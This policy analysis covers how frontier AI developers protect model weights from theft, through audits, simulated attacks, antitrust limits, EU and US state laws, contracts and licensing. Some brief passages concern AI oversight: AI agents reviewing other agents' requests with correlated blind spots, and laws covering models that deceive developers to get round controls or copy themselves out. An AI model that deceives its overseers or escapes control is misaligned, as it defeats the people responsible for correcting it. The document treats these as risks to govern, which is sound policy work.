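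Automated research adds a newer problem, because a company whose AI agents make most of the requests will be tempted to let other agents approve them. Suppose each reviewer, human or AI, misses 10% of malicious requests. Two people who make independent mistakes would both miss only 1%. Two copies of the same model would miss mostly the same requests, so they might both miss nearly 10%. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise against relying on agents to review other agents. A standard written before agents commonly made requests might require only "two authorised users", which would allow one agent to approve another's request.

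### Proving good security without publishing it

Rivals need to know that a company's defences work, but publishing the details would help attackers. Barrett and colleagues think developers can responsibly leave details such as vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors or an organisation for sharing security information can see them.

| Method | What a rival would learn | What an attacker could gain |
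|---|---|---|
| The company's own declaration | Whatever the company chooses to say | Little, unless the declaration is detailed |
| Outside audit | Whether the company passed, according to someone who looked | A description of the defences, if the auditor's files leak |
| Simulated attack by testers | Whether skilled people got in | A working route in, if the findings leak before repairs |
| Confidential report to a government body | Whatever the body is willing to confirm | Several companies' weaknesses, if the body's files leak |

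A company's own declaration that it meets a standard is easy to make and is the weakest evidence of compliance. AI Lab Watch complains that OpenAI's "High" security standard is so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a company meets it. A false declaration could damage a company's reputation if anybody discovered it, but vague wording makes discovery unlikely.

An outside auditor can check whether the declaration is accurate. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again. American law addressed this problem in financial auditing by requiring audit firms to rotate the partners in charge and barring the firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Gekker and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI security. They also want research on whether different assessors reach the same verdict about the same company,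 and whether companies that score well have fewer incidents. Without that research, it is unclear whether audits measure a company's security or mostly how well it prepares for audits.

Simulated attacks are harder to pass with paperwork alone because they test whether someone can get in. But testers may fail because the company gave them only two weeks and forbade them to trick its staff. Gekker and colleagues want specifications for the size of the team, its budget and the tactics it may use. To imitate a highly capable state attacker, the company could give testers an employee's login, access to its buildings and a full description of its systems, since a real state might obtain all of these over several years. The specifications could also set deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws, and require a second simulated attack to check whether the repairs worked.

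A government body can combine these methods and keep the details secret. It could tell Google only that OpenAI and Anthropic both meet SL4, which is all Google needs to know. It might also keep inspectors on site, just as the American nuclear regulator keeps at least two at every operating reactor. But companies would want to know what happens to their reports, and Meserole asks for clear rules on when the public could demand information that a company gave voluntarily. A foreign developer might not believe what an American agency says about American companies, and would be even less willing to let that agency inspect the developer's own systems.

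Hardware may eventually offer another way to check compliance. Some chips can produce a signed statement of what software they are running, which an outsider can verify without seeing the rest of the company's defences. Gekker and colleagues think this could let developers make believable promises to one another. The technology is at an early stage. A proposed open standard from the company OPAQUE would unlock weights only on approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence, not real chips, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. A signed statement also can't show that there isn't another copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

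Simulated attacks overseen by a government body seem the most convincing of the four established methods for SL4, with audits to cover what testers don't have time to try. For SL2 and SL3, a good commercial audit is probably enough, because commercial testers can imitate criminals quite well.

### What competition law lets rivals agree on

Competing companies have to be careful about what they agree to. The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without considering the reasons for them, but they usually judge a technical standard by its overall effect on competition.

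Rules intended to protect safety can still break competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. The process of writing a standard can also break the law. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to vote against allowing plastic conduit in an American safety code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that acting through this private code-writing process did not make them immune from competition law.

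Developers can probably agree legally on minimum requirements for protecting weights, and on a common test, if the requirements have a real security purpose and any company can take part. They can also warn one another about attacks. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Agreeing on prices to recover the cost of SL4 would almost certainly be illegal, and agreeing to release fewer models would be very risky.

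A common date for adopting SL4 falls somewhere in between. It would protect weights, but it would also slow everyone's research at the same time, and a lawyer challenging it could describe that as rivals agreeing not to compete. Collectively refusing to do business with a developer that didn't comply would be even riskier. The Frontier Model Forum says it has arrangements to keep its members' exchanges within the law. Even so, Meserole told Congress that effective information sharing depends on clear guidance about what competition and export control law allow. If companies are unsure, their lawyers will tend to advise them to share less.

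### How reliable a check has to be

In the earlier example of an assurance problem, a developer would secure its weights if it was more than 75% confident that its one rival would do the same. With four rivals, it needed about 93% confidence in each. A voluntary standard can give developers that confidence if the compliance checks are good enough.

Suppose a developer initially gives a rival a 50% chance of having secured its weights, and an audit passes 90% of well-protected companies. If the audit also passes half of the badly protected ones, a pass raises the developer's confidence only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, which is below the 75% line. For a pass to raise confidence above 75% with one rival, the audit has to pass fewer than 30% of badly protected companies. With four rivals, the limit is about 7%.

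Simulated attacks work the same way. Suppose a test team breaks into 60% of badly protected companies and 10% of well-protected ones. If one team fails to get in, confidence that the company is well protected rises from 50% to 69%. A second independent failure raises it to 84%, which is enough with one rival. With four rivals, confidence must pass 93%, which takes four independent failures. Attacks by teams using the same methods would add much less. An industry of five developers therefore needs far more rigorous testing than a pair does, and a declaration on a company's website is unlikely to be enough for either.

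Testing cannot solve free-riding, because a free-rider holds back on security even when it knows its rivals are secure. A standard could change that choice only by bringing a private reward, worth more than 1 in the earlier example. A certificate might provide that reward. Gekker and colleagues report that government and business customers increasingly want strong guarantees before they use AI for sensitive work, so a developer without the certificate could lose their business. But those customers mostly want to keep their own data private, so they may be satisfied with a certificate that doesn't cover whether a foreign state could steal the model.

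Developers could also reward contributors, as Olson suggested, by sharing threat warnings only with companies that meet the standard. But this would work against protecting weights, because the companies left out would be the ones with the weakest defences. A developer that wanted neither the certificate nor the warnings could still stay out.

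## Security required by law, government contract or licence

A developer can ignore a voluntary standard, and a free-rider has good reason to. A government can remove that choice by passing a law, buying only from secure companies, or requiring a licence. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws that deal with model-weight security, but none of these laws requires a particular RAND level.

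How far these measures help solve the collective-action problem depends on the answers to the five questions in the table. The question about internal use matters most for automated research, because a company may never sell a model that can do its researchers' work.

| Measure | Which developers? | Does it set a level of weight security? | Models used only internally? | Who checks? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
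| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Partly: "adequate" protection, against attackers the developer names | Partly: protection starts with training, but reports are due only when a model goes on the market | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No: developers describe their own practices and must follow them | Yes | State attorney general; no audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
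| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | No: as in California, but "in detail" | Yes | New state office and attorney general; no audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | No: as in California | Yes | Independent auditor every year from 2028; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
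| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon | Not in the act: the Pentagon writes the requirements | Only if a contract covers them | The Pentagon | Mainly loss of business |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | No published level | Unclear | Federal government | None for staying out |

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act legally requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the EU's Code of Practice supplies the detail. Companies may follow the Code or show that they comply with the Act by other appropriate means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, while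 Meta refused.

Signatories have to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their security should stop. According to the Code's text, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, these must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The first two resemble the attackers in RAND's SL3. The third could eventually include much more capable attackers, because signatories have to consider their models' current and expected capabilities. For a model that automates AI research, the expected attackers would include states. On that reading, the Code would require something like SL4 without being amended.

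A company could also read the Code less strictly, since it doesn't tie particular abilities to particular security levels. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that have to comply with the Code and SB 53, fills in SL3 for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's risk tiers or safeguards, and says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

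The Code has firmer rules for when security is too weak. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks, including the risk of theft, acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and reassess the risks and, where necessary, keep the model off the market or withdraw it. In 2025 Google removed its own language about putting development on hold, but as a signatory it has accepted a similar rule, although it still makes the first judgement about which risks are acceptable.

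#### The exemption for models weaker than open ones

A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from such a model, but the Code's text gives no method for comparing two models that are good at different things. On the general index that Raschka used in December 2026, a closed model scoring 330 would fall below the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337, but exempting the closed model would be a mistake if it were much better at AI research.

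The exemption also grows whenever somebody publishes a better model. A company might spend a year building defences for a model and then no longer have to maintain them because a competitor released a better one. The requirement also ends if the company publishes the weights itself, though it would first have to find the risks of doing so acceptable.

#### Reports and enforcement

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to send a security report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the Security Goal, the measures in place and how well they align with standards or guidance. The Code gives RAND's weight security report as an example of such guidance. The signatory's report also includes any available outside security reviews. The signatory can't black out anything unless national security law requires it to. It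 generally has to update the report on its best models every six months.

The AI Office can therefore compare the security of several competitors, which none of them can do alone. But the Code doesn't require it to tell one company how well another is protected, so the reports do little to reassure a developer that is waiting for its rivals to act first.

A model that stays inside the company may never get a separate report. The security commitment covers a model's "entire lifecycle", which begins with the main training run, according to EU guidelines that METR quotes. But the report is due only when a model goes on the market. If a company used a secret research model to improve a product, it would have to mention this in outline in its report on the product, but it wouldn't have to give the same account of the secret model's security as of the product's.

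The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The power to order changes may matter more than the fines, because the Commission's AI Office could use it to require stronger security from one company without first writing a general standard.

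The EU amended the AI Act that summer through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Wilson Sonsini notes that the amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk AI uses but left these enforcement powers alone. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes the amendments as expanding the AI Office's powers. It is doubtful that the office has enough people to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Few of them are likely to know how to test a company's defences against a foreign intelligence service.

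### Three states and one sentence about weights

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The three laws use almost identical words to require that the framework include weight security. California's law, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), refers to security practices that keep insiders and outsiders from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission.

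California's law covers insiders and tampering as well as outside theft, but it only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" security. A company could meet that requirement by saying it protects its weights against amateurs, because the law doesn't specify which attackers it must stop.

The law also doesn't define "unreleased", which can be read in two ways. It most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, including those behind a paid chatbot. But the same law requires developers to state a model's "release date", which seems to mean the day customers can first use it. On that meaning, the clause would stop applying once the model went on sale, although theft would do just as much harm. The first reading fits the law's purpose much better.

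All three laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about a month to perform that many, so the threshold covers only very large training runs. The main duties also apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trained an equally dangerous model would have to report serious incidents but wouldn't have to publish a framework.

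#### When a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It affects weight security mainly by making companies' own promises enforceable, since a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI, for example, has promised to tell the public if it relaxes its safeguards because a rival is less careful. If it did so in secret, the state attorney general could now sue.

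This works less well for Google, because its rule on comparable models lets it accept security below SL4 if its rivals do. Google could use that rule and still comply with its framework, and probably with SB 53.

The law may even discourage firm promises, because a company that promised SL4 by a certain date would risk a penalty if it was late, while one that promised "appropriate" security would risk almost nothing. Companies do have to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days and justify them. A material change like Google's unexplained deletion of its clause about other developers would now need a stated reason.

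#### Research models and silent thefts

The state laws cover companies' internal use of their models better than the EU's reporting rules do. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally and send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime largely by itself, or escapes control. The definition doesn't include speeding up AI research. The law therefore doesn't clearly require a developer to set a threshold for automated research unless the developer foresees that the research will lead to one of these harms. Meta's 2025 framework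 had no such threshold.

The reporting rule has a larger gap. A developer must report the theft of its weights within 15 days, but only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If an intelligence service copied a research model and used it to build better ones, nobody would be hurt at first, so the rule wouldn't apply. The New York and Illinois laws set the same condition. The laws might more easily cover a model that copied itself out, because they separately require a report when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

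As a result, other developers would often not hear of a theft, even though the attacker might use the same method on them next. The states also keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymous summaries. California's first summary is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

#### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) requires a developer to describe in detail how it "handles" weight security. That wording is slightly stronger than California's, and a vague paragraph would probably not satisfy it.

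The RAISE Act also creates an office, funded by developers, within the state's financial regulator. The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements. It could perhaps require companies to report which RAND security level they meet, in confidence if necessary. Requiring them to reach a particular level would be much harder to justify under a law about transparency.

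Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that SB 315 is the only one of the three laws that requires independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require that they be read on its premises and can forbid note-taking.

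The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, even if that framework is weak. For example, if the framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, the auditor can check whether they do. Without that requirement, the auditor has no basis for finding a violation when one person copies the weights alone, though they may criticise the company's internal controls.

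Employees may be a better source of information about weak security for a regulator than a yearly audit. A security engineer may know, for example, that everyone shares one administrator's password. California and Illinois protect employees who manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation, and require large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no such protection.

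Federal action could also block all three laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override all three.

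#### Whether the fines are large enough

Suppose a company with revenue of €100 billion could save €50 million a year by not adopting SL4. The largest EU fine would be €3 billion, so breaking a rule that required SL4 would lose the company money on average if the chance of that fine was above 1.7% a year. A state that could fine the company $1 million per violation would have to prove about 50 violations a year to have the same effect. The €50 million saving is invented, but the fines differ so much that the exact figure hardly matters.

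A court case could still cost a company more than the fine, since customers and investors would hear about it. State penalties seem big enough to make a company publish a document, which is cheap, but they are probably too small to make a reluctant company pay for SL4, even if a state amended its law to require it.

### Security as a condition of government contracts

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys and include them in its contracts. The requirements are meant to address insider threats, tampering and theft, but the act does not specify a RAND security level.

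Government contracts that require good security give would-be free-riders a private reward for it, but the reward has to exceed the cost. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company that earned all of that over two years and kept a fifth as profit would make $20 million a year. That wouldn't pay for security costing $50 million, though access to later and larger contracts might.

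A company could also build a separate, well-protected system for the Pentagon without improving the security of its other copies of the model, and a thief would then steal one of those. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover every copy, including those that serve ordinary customers. It would also have to cover research models that the company never sells, which goes far beyond the usual scope of a purchase condition.

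Mitch and colleagues studied a broader version, in which any developer that wanted to sell to the federal government would need authorisation. They would extend an existing programme for cloud companies, with three levels of requirements based on how sensitive the government's use was. They expect it to provide medium security, because developers can decline to take part and very strict rules might drive them away. The sensitivity of the government's data is also a poor guide to how much protection the weights need, because a model that helps with routine paperwork in one office may also automate research at the company that developed it.

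California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the federal government gets access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The order states explicitly that it does not create a licensing requirement. Early access helps officials find out what a model can do, but it doesn't make the weights harder to steal. If the government received its own copy of the weights, that copy could be stolen too.

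It isn't publicly known whether the framework asks companies about weight security. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

That same month, the government exercised more power under a different law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. These controls normally restrict what a company can send abroad or give to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

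The episode shows that the government can take a leading model off the market without waiting for Congress, and it could presumably use the same power to demand SL4. But withdrawing a model from customers mainly prevents misuse and distillation. The weights stay on the company's servers, and as Lohn pointed out about Mythos, a foreign government that can't try a model has more reason to steal it.

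An earlier export rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, dealt with weights more directly. It put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control and set security conditions for some of the foreign data centres that would hold advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Even if fully enforced, an export rule would have done little to protect weights stored in the United States, where most American developers keep their best models.

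### Proposals for licences, hazard levels and examiners

Licensing would be the most direct way to require SL4, because a developer couldn't go ahead without a licence. The difficult choice is which activity should need one. A licence to sell wouldn't cover a research model that the company keeps for itself. A licence to train would, but officials would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. A licence for extensive internal use fits automated research best, though it would require inspectors who could tell when that use had begun.

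Mitch and colleagues describe the fullest version of such a system. Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department, and developers of high-risk models would register them, assess their own security and submit a security plan. The institute would approve the plan, inspect the site and send its own testers to try to break in. It could impose escalating fines and eventually suspend a company's operations. One of its goals would be to protect against attacks by states.

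They would sort models into tiers by the computing power used in training. This is easy to measure in advance but an imperfect guide to danger, since better methods let a later model do more with the same computing power.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would instead use hazard levels, each with matching safeguards, and place federal examiners inside the companies. The levels resemble biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stronger precautions with more dangerous germs. An ordinary chatbot could stay at SL2 or SL3, while a model that automates research would need SL4. Companies would therefore pay for the strictest protection only for models that need it.

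Permanent on-site examiners would also suit weight security better than a yearly audit. A company can prepare for an audit, but an examiner who works there every day would notice if staff routinely bypassed the approval system. American bank regulators already keep examiners at the largest banks. The risks are that examiners become friendly with the people they supervise, or that a foreign intelligence agency recruits an examiner.

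Hazard levels need reliable measurements, which may not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposed federal framework for relying on methods that "do not yet exist", including measures of AI self-improvement and a body of certified assessors. It says the framework compresses several years of work into single sentences. This criticism seems right, given how difficult it was to decide whether Anthropic had doubled its pace of progress. A legislature could still start with the parts that are ready, such as limits on access to weights, and add the rest later.

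The "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan draft in Congress, would license auditors rather than developers. Large developers would have to hire one of these independent, federally overseen organisations (DLA Piper, 2026). This could make audits more consistent than under Illinois's law, which lets the company pick any competent auditor. The draft wouldn't raise security unless Congress also specified what level of security auditors should check for.

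The mildest option is for the government to help companies without requiring anything of them. Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing intelligence, lending companies government testers and opening official vetting programmes to company staff. They rate this option lowest for security, because only the companies that want help would get it. But help works well alongside a requirement, since a company ordered to stop foreign spies can fairly complain if the government won't share what it knows about them.

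### Arguments for a mandate

A mandate can end free-riding if the penalty is large enough. In the earlier example with two developers, a fine above 1 was enough if a violator was certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were only one in four, the fine would have to exceed 4.

A mandate also gives developers that are afraid to act alone the common timetable they need. Because rivals haven't agreed on the date among themselves, it doesn't create a problem under competition law. Anthropic says it can't commit to its SL4 recommendation alone, so a credible mandate would remove its main stated reason for not committing.

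Opponents reply that a mandate isn't necessary. Developers already want to protect their property and reputations, several have published security frameworks, and the biggest have plenty of money and expertise. This is a reasonable case against requiring SL2 or perhaps SL3, but a much weaker one against requiring SL4, which companies have less private reason to implement.

Legislators also face the harder question of whether to act before anyone has seen the harm. The first *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, says that early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. California chose to require disclosure after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required reasonable protection of the most powerful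 models against sophisticated attackers, including those behind long-running state operations.

Delaying rules on weight security is riskier than delaying many other rules, because some of the security work takes years and nobody can undo a theft. A law could reduce the risk of acting too early by making companies prepare now and requiring full SL4 only when a model nears the research automation level. Companies would have to pay for the preparation even if no model ever neared that level, but it would cost much less than running every model at SL4.

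### Arguments against, and how well they hold up

Strict security would slow research, and if only American or European companies had to adopt it, foreign competitors could catch up. If SL4 slowed research by 10%, developers would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a rival state were nine months behind and a theft would erase that entire lead, SL4 would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than about 13 percentage points to save more of the lead, on average, than it lost.

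In the earlier example of five developers facing independent attacks, upgrading all of them cut the chance of at least one theft from 67.2% to 9.6%, saving an average of 5.2 months a year. With one attacker who makes a single attempt on the easiest target, upgrading cut the chance from 20% to 2% and saved 1.6 months, only slightly more than the research time lost to SL4. If SL4 slowed research by 30%, the loss would be 3.6 months, and upgrading would no longer be worthwhile in the second case. These figures understate the case for security because they leave out every other harm from theft, but they show why somebody should measure the slowdown before a legislature requires SL4 for many models.

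Rules also go out of date. A law that specified today's encryption and access controls might force companies to spend money on defences that attackers had learned to avoid. The usual solution is to write the goal into law and leave the methods to a regulator. The American nuclear regulator does something similar. It defines the attackers that a power plant must be able to defeat, and regularly tests the guards with mock attacks. RAND's security levels are also defined by the attackers to be defeated, so a law could adopt them as goals without fixing the methods.

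American nuclear rules don't require a plant's owner to defend it against attack by an enemy state, because that is the government's job. To meet SL4, however, AI companies would have to resist many operations by states. A legislature that followed the nuclear precedent might therefore give supporters of a mandate less than they want, requiring roughly SL3 from the companies and making the government responsible for much of the rest.

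Foreign developers are a more serious limit on regulation. A country can regulate companies that operate or sell in its territory, as the EU and New York do, but it can't inspect a foreign laboratory that doesn't seek customers there or recall weights that a foreign company has published. As long as the best closed models are American, an American law could still provide much of the needed security, but meeting Google's condition that the entire field take part would also require an agreement with other countries.

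Giving the state more control over AI also carries a danger. An official who can suspend a developer for weak security can threaten suspension for other reasons, such as the developer's politics or its refusal to do certain work for the government. Inspectors would learn commercial secrets, and a government could use its access to take a model for itself. This concern is more than theoretical, because in June 2026 the government removed two models under a law that Congress hadn't written for AI releases.

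A well-designed statute could leave a government with less arbitrary power than it used that month. It could limit inspectors to security matters, require written reasons, let companies appeal to a court and forbid officials from copying the weights. These limits would not stop a government determined to abuse its position, but such a government can already act through export controls, and there is no published standard for weight security that a company could meet to protect itself.

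Smaller companies might suffer too, because strict rules favour those that can afford them. The revenue thresholds in the state laws address this by exempting small companies, but they leave a gap. A small company's model that automates research is as useful to a thief as a large company's. Public money for small companies' security would be better than an exemption because it would close this gap, and it would probably cost less than dealing with a theft.

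Nobody can yet say from experience which kind of rule produces the best security. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance in the industries they studied to draw firm conclusions. Some rules also lapse, as the federal programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants did in July 2023, when Congress let it expire after more than fifteen years. A developer that expected an AI law to lapse too might delay the most expensive work until it did.
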